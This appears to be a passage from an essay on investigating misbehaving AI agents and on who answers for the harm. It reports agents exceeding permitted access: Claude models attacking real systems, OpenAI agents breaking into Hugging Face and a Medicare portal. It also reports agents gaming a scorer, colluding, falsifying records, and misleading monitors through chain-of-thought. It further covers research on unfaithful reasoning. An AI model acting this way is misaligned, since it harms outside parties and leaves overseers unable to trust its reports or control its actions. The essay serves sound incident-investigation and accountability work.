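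The essay lists ten cases in which alarming behaviour turned out to have a more benign explanation. In one, models solving maths problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, which looked like self-preservation. The prompt had left unclear whether the maths or the shutdown instruction took priority, and the behaviour disappeared once this was clarified. The cases were chosen to make a point, so they don't show how often such explanations are right. *Model Incrimination* addresses the same problem with six test environments in which models behave in worrying ways, so that investigators can practise finding the cause.

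In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment that applied most of the available methods to the same events. During security exercises, four Claude models had gained access to real computer systems. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in PyPI, a public library of Python software, while repeatedly writing that its surroundings were simulated.

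### Asking the agent

The easiest method is to ask the model. It can reread its transcript, but the transcript doesn't record the computation behind each step, so the model's answer may be little better than an outside reader's guess.

Anthropic asked more carefully, by cutting a transcript off at a chosen point, inserting a question from a human and collecting many answers. This shows how the model would have replied if someone had interrupted it there. The answers depended heavily on how the question was worded. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's. When Anthropic asked whether the model was authorised to access the system, it said yes 75% of the time. Anthropic then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, and the model conceded every time that it did not.

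An investigator who asked only the first question would have recorded an honest misunderstanding instead of an admission. But the second question strongly suggests its own answer, so the admission is weak evidence that the model had known this all along.

Mythos 5 was less consistent. It acknowledged possible real harm in 27% of answers when the question was described as a private note, and in 13% otherwise. When it admitted some chance of harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. The model withdrew the admission in 56% of these cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%. It once put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered this to 1 or 2% when challenged. Anthropic points out that contradictory answers can't all be honest reports of what the model believed.

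Such answers can suggest what to test next, but they can't establish the cause by themselves.

### Reading the chain of thought

The model writes its chain of thought before acting, so the chain of thought, unlike a later answer, could have caused the action. But a faithful explanation must name the factors that actually produced the action, and long before coding agents were common, researchers had reason to doubt that chains of thought do this.

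Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models multiple-choice questions preceded by examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often, even when it was wrong, and gave other reasons for their choice. Lanham and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it to see whether the final answer changed. The results varied widely by task, and on some tasks the answer seldom changed, so the written steps can't have mattered much there.

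Those experiments used models that had only been prompted to think aloud. Companies later trained models to reason before answering, but the problem remained. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues added hints to questions and examined the cases where the model used one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

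In July 2026, Anthropic described three of the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe that their targets were part of a simulation. It revised this diagnosis in September. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards that conclusion, and says it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based only on the model's own statements.

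Part of the evidence came from showing fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the incident without the rest of the transcript. They judged 79% of the results to be likely signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion in its reasoning in only three cases, or about 1%. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the fresh copies had not seen the instruction about having no internet access, which gave the original model a legitimate reason to suspect a simulation, but this difference probably doesn't explain a gap this large.

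The written reasoning misled software as well. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the chain of thought, which led it to judge that nothing real was at risk. When Anthropic removed the chain of thought and left the user's messages, tool calls and results, the system flagged about 50%.

Anthropic nevertheless says that it trusts chains of thought and follow-up answers more than its other methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That seems like too much trust after July. The case for reading them is stronger if researchers use them to generate hypotheses, as *If we had a misalignment warning shot* proposes.

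In the essay's example, a model called Kimi K2 Thinking had to add an automatic check to a software library and then commit a small file. The check blocked the commit because of old errors in the library. In 13% of runs, the model got the commit through with a workaround that violated its instructions. Its reasoning included remarks that fixing the errors would be a lot of work, which suggested something like laziness. If that were the cause, fewer errors should mean fewer workarounds, and the rate did fall steadily as the researchers removed errors. They also considered whether the model had mistakenly thought it should leave the errors alone, but when they asked it what someone else should do in that situation, it never recommended leaving them.

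The researchers then looked for signs that the model knew its user would disapprove. The model could choose how broadly a reviewer would check its work. If it had been trying to hide its workarounds, it should have chosen a narrow review more often after using one than after fixing all the errors, but the researchers never saw this. They conclude that the laziness was real but that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment. They add that they could easily be wrong, since the model may have recognised the test or misunderstood the choice.

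### Finding the decisive step

Even an accurate chain of thought is hard to use if it runs to thousands of steps. Failure attribution is the task of finding the step where a run went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang et al., 2025) introduced Who&When, the benchmark that is the usual starting point. It contains failure logs from 127 systems of cooperating agents. In each log, people have marked the agent responsible and the decisive step, which is the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed.

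The best method in that study identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step only 14.2% of the time. *Abduct, Act, Predict* (2025) describes a later method that asks a model to work out what would have happened if a step had gone differently. It found the right step about 47% of the time in automatically built systems and 29% in hand-built ones. Newer models may do better, but at those rates an attribution is only a suggestion about where to start reading. The reference answers are also human judgments, which nobody tested by correcting each step and running the system again.

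An agent can make the decisive choice long before it causes damage. In Mythos 5's 1,881-action transcript, the model settled on its plan at about action 67 and carried it out around action 1,400. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the decision, the model acknowledged that they might in about 88% of answers, but by action 250 the rate had dropped to about 15%. An investigator who questioned the model only at the time of the damage would have got almost no acknowledgements.

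Some failures may not have a single decisive step. Anthropic inserted a reminder to stay within the task shortly before Mythos 5's harmful actions. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% when three of its own turns came in between. It never stopped without a reminder. Anthropic suspects that the model continues a course of action largely because it is already on it. If so, the cause is spread over many steps that each look minor.

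Failure attribution is also difficult when the mistake is an omission. The decisive mistake in the deletion job may have been not asking what "inactive" meant, and logs don't record questions the agent didn't ask.

### Running it again with one thing changed

Counterfactual replay is the most direct way to test whether part of the input mattered. The investigator restores the session to a point before the action, changes only that part and lets the agent continue. Model output varies from run to run, so the investigator has to run both the original and the changed version repeatedly and compare how often the agent takes the action.

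Suppose the mail-order company suspects the old newsletter script. It restores the code, the request and a copy of the customer database, then runs the agent 20 times with the script present and 20 times without it. The agent's job deletes the telephone customers' data in 18 of the 20 runs with the script and in 3 of the 20 without it.

The rates are 90% and 15%, a difference of 75 percentage points. With so few runs, the size of the effect is uncertain, and a 95% interval for the difference is about 46 to 87 points. But if the script had no effect, a gap this large would occur by chance only about three times in a million. Since nothing else changed, the company can conclude that the script's presence makes this deletion much more likely for this agent on this task.

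The rates also say something about the original deletion. If they are accurate, 1,000 runs with the script would produce about 900 deletions, and the same runs without it would produce about 150. Even if all 150 were among the 900, the other 750 would not have happened without the script. The chance that the original deletion depended on it is therefore at least

(0.90 − 0.15) / 0.90 ≈ 0.83

or 83%, assuming that the replays reproduce the original conditions.

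This result is strong but limited. The deletion happened three times without the script, and including the script did not guarantee it. The result doesn't show what the agent was trying to do, or that the script's definition of "inactive" was responsible. Removing the file also shortened the input, which could have kept the harness from trimming the page about telephone orders. More replays, again with invented results, could distinguish between these possibilities.

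| What the agent receives | Runs that delete the telephone customers |
|---|---|
| Script present | 18 of 20 |
| Script removed | 3 of 20 |
| Script replaced by an unrelated file of the same length | 4 of 20 |
| Script present, but without its definition of "inactive" | 3 of 20 |
| Script present, and a request that says telephone orders count as activity | 0 of 20 |

The third row makes the file's length an unlikely cause, and the fourth suggests that the definition is the cause. The last row shows that the script has this effect only when the request is vague. The script and the request are both causes, and the company could prevent the deletion by changing either. Replays can't show whether the engineer should have written a clearer request. The results might be quite different with another model or another ambiguous word.

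Anthropic's replays with Opus 4.7 follow the same pattern. The model engaged with the real company's system in about 69% of unmodified replays. Adding a registration record that showed a real, long-established business left the rate at about 67%. A notice that access was not permitted cut it to about 23%, and an explicit prohibition from the operator cut it to zero. The model's actions evidently depended on whether it thought the attack was authorised, and hardly at all on whether it thought the company was real. Knowing this helps in choosing a warning that would work.

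Replays of Mythos 5 showed that what the model wrote could change without changing what it did. Just before the model committed to its plan, stronger evidence that the target was a real system raised the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It acted outside the exercise in about 45% of replays either way. Only a direct statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from using its original route, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to carry out the same plan. The model's statements about a simulation therefore explain less of its behavior than they seem to, although certainty that the system was real did affect what it did.

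A replay can also change the behaviour it is meant to measure. Anthropic's internal research model had stopped its attack after recognising a real company, but in replays from that point it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. When Anthropic inserted a sentence at the start of the model's reasoning stating that the environment was real, the model always backed off. Inserting a neutral sentence raised the rate to 14%. Part of any effect may therefore come from the interruption, so it is safer to compare a change with an equally intrusive but neutral one than with no change.

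All this requires more than a transcript. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists the saved message history and a snapshot of the file system as the minimum. Live services that the agent used may have changed since the run, so another model may have to simulate their replies, as in some of Anthropic's replays. Even if the run is well preserved, a replay may turn out differently. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) cites work that treats the randomness in models' decisions as a fundamental limit on reconstructing what an agent did. An investigator can estimate how often a model would act in a certain way, but can't recover the randomness that decided the original run.

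### Looking inside the model

As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent, which might reveal something the model didn't write. Anthropic used two interpretability tools to study its incidents. One turns activations into a paragraph of ordinary language, and the other measures how closely an activation resembles those that typically come before a given word.

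Mythos 5 explicitly described its environment as simulated in 234 of its actions. For 44 of them (19%), the first tool's description indicated that the environment was real, although nothing in the surrounding text suggested this. The second tool found traces of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar text. Both results suggest that the model may have had doubts it didn't express.

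Anthropic calls this evidence weak and inconclusive on its own, which seems right. The first tool can generate false claims, and the second returns only a score for a single word. Some of the results also have an innocent explanation. In 4% of the answers in which Mythos 5 described its actions as harmless, the first tool repeatedly reported that the model was rationalising. But the model was writing an argument for continuing, so the tool may only have been describing the text.

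Even a perfect reading of the activations would show only what the model represented. To show that a doubt, or its absence, affected the action, researchers would have to replay the run with the activations altered and see whether the model acted differently. This requires access to the model's internals, which companies usually don't give to customers who pay to use a model.

### Tracing a tendency to training

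Explaining why a model responds to its input as it does requires looking at how it was trained. Anthropic searched its training records for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no single root cause. Milder forms did occur in training. For example, in about 0.025% of episodes the model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour on the grounds that a website was only a mock-up. The websites in those episodes were mock-ups, so the model may have learned to assume a simulation whenever it was unsure. But this behaviour became less common as training went on, which we wouldn't expect if training had consistently rewarded it.

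Comparing models provides better evidence. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them on tasks designed to teach it appropriate limits, including impossible tasks that rewarded only admitting failure. It released the version trained without these tasks because its employees found it more usable. Later, the company took a copy from midway through training and trained it further with more of these tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, this copy averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic now thinks that leaving out the tasks was a mistake and probably contributed to the released model's behaviour.

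This experiment replays training instead of a single run, and it has similar limits. It shows that more of this training reduces the tendency, but not where the tendency first came from. A model also graded the results, as it did in much of the assessment. Only the developer could have run the experiment, which is a good reason to involve outsiders when the developer's own model is under investigation.

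### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face. They were among about 1,200 agents that had been exchanging messages during a security evaluation, although OpenAI had meant them to work in isolation. Three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days on OpenAI's premises investigating why the agents did it. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports their findings.

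The six days were spread over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI had planned only the first visit, but invited the team back as questions about the data arose. Wijk and colleagues took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

They worked mainly from a copy of the agents' message board, from which they recovered more than 70,000 messages and files, and from about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' original chains of thought. At first they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Transcripts selected this way can show what the intruders did, but they leave out agents that used the board without joining in and may make the intrusion look like the whole purpose. The later set covered agents chosen because they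 had used the board, so it gave a better view of what they had been working on beforehand.

The main finding on motive was that the agents seemed to want to learn how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked, more than to steal answers. Many were already confident, correctly, that their tasks were impossible to complete in the required way. They had also concluded from a paper about the benchmark that the scorer would check how they had obtained their results. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had not used such a check. The agents recognised that the break-in was outside their task, but joined in because they thought it would help the group cheat.

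This differs from the earlier account in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, which said the goal was to steal test solutions. The right fix depends on which account is correct. If the agents were mainly trying to get the answers, protecting the answers better might have removed the motive. If they looked for a way around the scorer because the tasks were impossible, removing those tasks or letting the agent report that it can't proceed would make more sense. Anthropic found some support for this in its own incident. When it gave its internal research model a way to end the exercise without penalty, the model always did so within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

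How far to trust the finding depends partly on how well AI agents read the evidence. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol agents search them and summarise the results. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the team could check only some of it by hand. The investigators say the agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time and often accepted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. The summaries may therefore make the investigated agents' motives look better, or their cooperation more impressive, than they were.

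GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation, and made up about 5% of the agents involved. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied to them, but aren't confident they would have noticed. Using a different company's model could have reduced the risk of being lied to, but not the general unreliability of such models. The investigators did not have time to read everything themselves.

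The transcripts were also incomplete, covering a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. They had no times for individual actions, so the team estimated them. Some agents had falsified parts of their records, although the investigators found only small and obvious cases.

The team couldn't run the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI said the model was unavailable even to its own researchers. So they could read the model's reasoning, but couldn't question it or rerun its decisions with something changed. Their account of its motives rests largely on the agents' chains of thought and their messages to one another. The messages are a useful second source because the agents had practical reasons to tell one another what they were doing, but the same models wrote both.

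OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on seven questions, which covered the agents' instructions, actions and reasoning, and whether the evaluation had contributed to the behaviour. The questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. One OpenAI researcher said the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they took instructions from one another, but the team could not pursue this.

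OpenAI could also redact any information that wasn't public. It limited the report to thirty original excerpts from the chains of thought, so the investigators paraphrased others. They say that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit that they made some decisions about the report partly because they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders, which is a reason to call the investigation independent only with some qualification.

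### The access METR asks for

On 28 July, the day before the first visit, METR published a proposal, *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to track such incidents and investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it closely. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

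Some of METR's questions are about the behaviour itself, including how the agent's reasoning developed, whether it tried to deceive people and whether it would have gone further under other conditions. The others are about the root cause, such as whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned remedy would address it. METR asks for much broader access than the Hugging Face team had.

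| Access METR asks for | What it would help to establish | What the Hugging Face team had |
|---|---|---|
| Running every model involved, in similar situations | Which conditions produce the behaviour | One of the two main models |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments themselves | What the agents read, wrote and did | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | How the company built the evaluation and collected the records | Conversations with nine researchers |
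| Automated searches of the training data | How often similar behaviour occurred in training | Training was out of scope |
| Models retrained without parts of the data, for the most thorough investigations | Whether those parts caused the behaviour | Training was out of scope |

METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower ones could establish the basic facts sooner. Anthropic's incidents may provide a better test of the proposal. Anthropic has signed an agreement that gives METR eight weeks, with an option to extend. It also gives METR wide-ranging access to transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic's employees are allowed to share confidential information with the investigators.

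The mail-order company could not expect access like this from its supplier, and wouldn't need it to explain one misread word. To run the replays themselves and find out whether to correct the newsletter script, its engineers would need the full input, a snapshot of the files and continued access to the same version of the model. If the supplier had since withdrawn that version, they could only test a newer one, which might not make the same mistake.

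## Who answers for the action when it does harm?

If the replays confirm that the old newsletter script led the agent to equate activity with logins, the mail-order company can correct the script. But it still owes 4,100 customers an answer, and at least five parties contributed to the deletion.

| Party | What it knew | What it controlled |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer who made the request | What she meant by "inactive" | The wording, and whether to see a plan first |
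| The colleague who approved the code | What the code did | Whether to accept this version |
| The mail-order company | That some customers order only by telephone | Who may delete customers, and whether anyone tries the job on a copy first |
| The maker of the coding tool | That agents sometimes misread vague requests | When the agent stops to ask, and what the harness trims |
| The developer of the model | How the model behaved in its own tests | The model's training, and the warnings to customers |

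(One company can fill both of the last two roles, as Anthropic does with Claude Code.)

Only the company as a whole had both the knowledge and the control needed to prevent the harm. Customer service knew the one fact that would have saved the accounts, but had no part in the change. The engineer and her colleague could each have stopped the job, but neither was thinking about telephone orders. The two suppliers had probably never heard of these customers.

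### Many hands

Philosophers described this pattern long before coding agents existed. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) revisits four barriers to accountability that Helen Nissenbaum, one of its co-authors, identified in 1996. The best known, the problem of "many hands", arises when so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for it. Another is the habit of treating bugs as inevitable and therefore nobody's fault. The other two are that people can blame the computer itself, and that companies can own software while refusing liability for it.

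Nissenbaum's main example was the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave at least six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Its software had errors, but the manufacturer had also removed hardware safeguards found in earlier models and was slow to believe the first complaints. No one person had done all of this, but Nissenbaum warned that if people stop looking for those responsible whenever a case is complicated, they come to accept such harms as accidents for which nobody is to blame.

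All four barriers could appear in the mail-order case. The company might tell customers that "the AI" had deleted their accounts, or that every program has bugs, and its suppliers might point to their terms of service. Many hands make responsibility hard to find and divide, but they do not remove it.

### A gap that nobody can fill?

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, makes the stronger claim that neither the manufacturer nor the operator of a machine that learns can be morally responsible or liable for its behaviour. He assumes that a person is responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it, meaning that she knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently. The manufacturer or operator of an ordinary machine meets this condition because the machine's behaviour is predictable, but the behaviour of a machine that learns is in principle unpredictable, even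 to them. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't bridge.

Unpredictable behaviour doesn't necessarily mean a lack of control. A dog's owner can't predict which visitor it will bite, but she can still be held responsible for leaving the gate open. Similarly, nobody at the mail-order company could have predicted this particular misreading, but they could have expected an agent to misread a vague word sooner or later. The deletion job was also an ordinary program, so a trial run would have shown whom it would delete.

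The argument fits PocketOS better, because the agent itself deleted the database and nobody could inspect its choice beforehand. But people had left a powerful token within its reach.

Some philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. In one version of this view, a machine has no right to act freely, so a person who sets it to work lends it her own right to act and thereby accepts responsibility before it does anything. Loris Degioanni, the founder of the security company Sysdig, makes a more practical version of the argument in Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?*. He argues that an agent's autonomy begins with tasks, credentials and tools that people give it.

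This seems right about who should have to answer, but it doesn't settle who deserves blame, because a person can agree in advance to answer for an outcome she could not reasonably have prevented. It also gives little help in choosing among five parties, since several of them handed the agent something.

Other philosophers divide the responsibility gap into four. A culpability gap exists if nobody deserves blame. A moral accountability gap exists if the people involved can't explain to others what happened and why, and a public accountability gap exists if citizens can't get such an explanation from an institution. An active responsibility gap exists if people don't know they are supposed to prevent a harm, or lack the means or motivation to do so.

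The division is useful because the gaps need different remedies. The deletion may leave a small culpability gap that no reform would close, because everyone involved acted fairly ordinarily. The gap in active responsibility was larger and easier to fix. If the company had made customer service responsible for checking any bulk deletion, someone who knew about telephone orders would have had a reason to review this one.

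### The nearest person

Sometimes the wrong person gets the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) studies this in accidents involving complex automated systems and in the media coverage of them. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and the technological system keeps its reputation, according to a summary by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers in industry.

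One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots made serious errors at the controls. But the automation had left them with little practice in flying by hand at high altitude, and it returned control to them when the speed sensors had just failed.

The colleague who approved the deletion job is in a similar position. Her name is on the approval, so she is the easiest person to blame, although the approval shows little about what she could have understood. The Linux kernel makes the human submitter take full responsibility for an agent's code. A rule like that can be fair if submitters are free to refuse code they don't understand, but it is much less fair to an employee whose manager has asked for twice as many merges.

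An essay on AIhub adds that such people correct the system every day, and that others then credit the AI with the resulting reliability. If the colleague had caught the login test, the statistics would have included one more successful agent task. Recording the errors that reviewers catch would help as much as recording the ones they miss.

The idea can be abused. A reviewer who ignored an obvious defect is at fault, even if her employer designed the process badly. Before blaming a reviewer, an investigator should find out how much time and information she had, and whether she could have said no.

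### Four meanings of "responsible"

People who ask who is responsible may want someone to blame, an explanation, compensation or a repair. These can come from different parties.

| Kind of responsibility | What it depends on | Where it probably falls in the mail-order case |
|---|---|---|
| Moral blame | Someone did worse than they should have | Perhaps the managers who let a deletion job go live without a trial run, perhaps nobody |
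| Duty to explain | Someone has the records, or can get them | The company, with help from its suppliers |
| Legal liability | A statute, a contract or proof of negligence | Mainly the company |
| Duty to repair | Someone is able to fix the damage or its cause | The company for the accounts, the engineer for the script, the suppliers for the agent's habits |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* observes that people expect an account of what happened when something goes wrong, and that complex systems make responsibility harder to assign. The duty to explain should therefore be treated separately from blame. A company can owe its customers an explanation even if nobody there is to blame, and customers can't tell whether anybody is to blame without that explanation.

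### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to imposing a duty to keep evidence, but only for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically. Their suppliers and the organisations that use them must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 14 requires that the systems be designed so people can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias and stop them. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, so a reviewer with no power to refuse would not satisfy the requirement.

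Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. A coding agent that writes a database job for a mail-order company is probably not high-risk in any case. Even if it were, keeping logs for six months would be too short for the customer who orders one hamper every Christmas. The Act also prescribes exact log entries only for remote biometric identification systems, so a lawful log can lack the field that an auditor needs.

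The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats evidence quite differently. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which was also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It counts software as a product, including AI systems, and makes the manufacturer liable for a defect without proof of negligence. (Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.)

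The injured person must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which would be very hard for someone who can't see inside an agent. To help, the directive lets a court order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it holds, with protection for trade secrets, if the person presents enough facts to make the claim plausible. If the manufacturer fails to do so, the court must presume the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claim is likely to be true but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The manufacturer can rebut either presumption.

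Suppose an agent deletes a user's family photographs while tidying her laptop. She could ask the court to order disclosure of the trajectory and of any earlier reports of similar deletions. A supplier that withheld them would start the case at a disadvantage. The outcome is less clear if the supplier never kept the trajectory, because a court can only order disclosure of evidence that exists. The rule on excessive difficulty might then help her.

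The directive would do little about the deleted mail-order accounts. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property, or the loss of data that they don't use professionally. The company's customer records are professional data, and its lost sales are not covered.

A California law in force since January 2026 bars the scapegoat defence in civil cases. Someone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused it autonomously. That would cover the mail-order company and both of its suppliers. But the law doesn't decide which of them has to pay, and it leaves other defences intact, including those based on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. A developer could therefore still use a version of Matthias's argument, by saying that no reasonable developer would have foreseen what the agent did.

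### Two rulings on automated systems

In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for false information its chatbot gave a customer. The chatbot had told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a bereavement fare after his trip, which the airline's policy did not allow. The tribunal took Air Canada to be arguing, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this remarkable. It ruled that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot, and awarded Moffatt about C$812 including interest and fees. The small-claims decision does not bind other courts, and a false statement is easier to judge than an action. Still, few courts seem likely to let a company avoid liability by arguing that its software is a separate legal person.

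Many legal questions depend on what somebody knew, which is harder to settle for software. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered automatic currency trades made at about 250 times the market price. A fault on Quoine's trading platform had triggered the trades, and Quoine reversed them. Part of the dispute was whether B2C2 had known of the mistake when its program made the trades. The court looked at the programmer's state of mind because the program was deterministic, meaning it would always give the same output for the same input.

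That reasoning would work for the finished deletion job, which is also deterministic, but it works less well for the agent that wrote the job. Nobody decided in advance how the agent would interpret "inactive", so there may be no programmer whose knowledge a court could use. The court might then have to ask what the engineer, the reviewer or the supplier should have known, and much of the evidence would come from the session records.

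### What suppliers promise

The company could also sue its suppliers for breach of contract, but under their standard terms it could recover little. The terms OpenAI and Anthropic offered in 2025 were very similar.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on liability to a business | Fees from the previous 12 months | Fees from the previous 12 months |
| Limit on liability to an individual user | $100, or fees from the previous 12 months if higher | $100, or fees from the previous six months if higher |
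| Who must check the output | The customer | The customer |
| Protection for businesses against other people's copyright claims | Yes, with conditions | Yes, with conditions |

Both sets of business terms also excluded indirect losses such as lost profits, with some exceptions. Suppose the mail-order company pays $2,000 a month for its agents, and each lost customer would have spent $300 a year. The limit on liability is $24,000, but the company loses $1.23 million in sales in the first year. Even if it won in court, it could recover at most 2% of that, and quite possibly nothing if the court classed the lost sales as indirect losses. A large business may be able to negotiate better terms.

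A supplier can reasonably limit its risk from businesses it knows nothing about. But the clause on checking shifts blame for the model's failures to the customer's reviewer, even though the supplier knows far more about how its model fails. Suppliers do protect customers against copyright claims, which shows that they will accept some risks when customers demand it.

These limits bind only the parties to the contract. Under the Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can't use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to an injured person. An outsider who never agreed to the limits may still have trouble finding out that anything has happened.

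### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia), an internal OpenAI model was researching public spending on medicines in Australia. It got into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent had found a way around blocks on its access.

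Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, had no contract with OpenAI and noticed nothing. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next, using almost 100 pages of e-mails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident during a review of past runs |
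| 10 September | OpenAI e-mails an inbox for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the e-mail, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability and takes the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the incident |

OpenAI sent the notice 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after learning of it. In the e-mail, OpenAI said the model had made the server run instructions without a password, read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials.

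OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting those affected. His second reason, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, was that staff had seen the matter as a technical one for their technical counterparts. He also agreed with a suggestion that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's e-mail, Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports.

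That is the most important admission in the case because, as far as anyone has shown, for 83 days the only known evidence that an outsider had been harmed was in the records of the company whose agent caused the harm. Services Australia had its own logs, and after the e-mail its staff used them to check whether the agent had done only what OpenAI described. But nobody had a reason to look before the e-mail, and an agency that kept its logs for 60 days would have already deleted the relevant ones.

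The agency's logs also recorded only what reached its server, so the government depended on OpenAI to learn why the agent was there and what else it had tried. The known extent of the incidents grew after September, when the deputy prime minister described the agent's contact with three other government sites as entirely normal. By the October hearing, OpenAI had confirmed access to data, some of it non-public, on at least five.

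Outsiders still can't settle some basic facts. Edison, in *Australia Plans New Law to Hold AI Companies Liable*, lists credentials among what the model retrieved, which contradicts OpenAI's e-mail. OpenAI's account is closer to the source, but the company also has more to lose. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the government has published its review's recommendations but not the full report, and Albanese cited national security as the reason.

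The government was also slow to tell the public. Eight days after the e-mail arrived, the agency's security chief wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree to publish nothing without mutual consent. Albanese announced the breach on 24 September.

The four kinds of responsibility did not all fall on one party in this case. OpenAI accepted blame and gave an explanation, although a late one. Services Australia had to do much of the repair, and so far nobody has faced legal liability. Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) records calls for a prosecution, but offences of unauthorised access generally require someone to have intended the access, and OpenAI says it did not intend it. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* states that the agent broke no current law, but its evidence is only that the federal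 police told parliament they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. No court has ruled on whether the agent's actions broke the law.

On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of its review. They include compulsory reporting of such incidents and possible criminal penalties, including for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent a model's harmful conduct. That offence would depend on the company's precautions rather than on what the agent intended, and the company would again hold most of the evidence about those precautions. The government plans to introduce its AI legislation in 2027.

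Until then, companies decide for themselves whether to tell the victims. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged this to parliament and said they would welcome a legal duty to do so, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. OpenAI now promises to notify affected parties before it fully understands an incident, and it told the New South Wales government about another incident within 48 hours.

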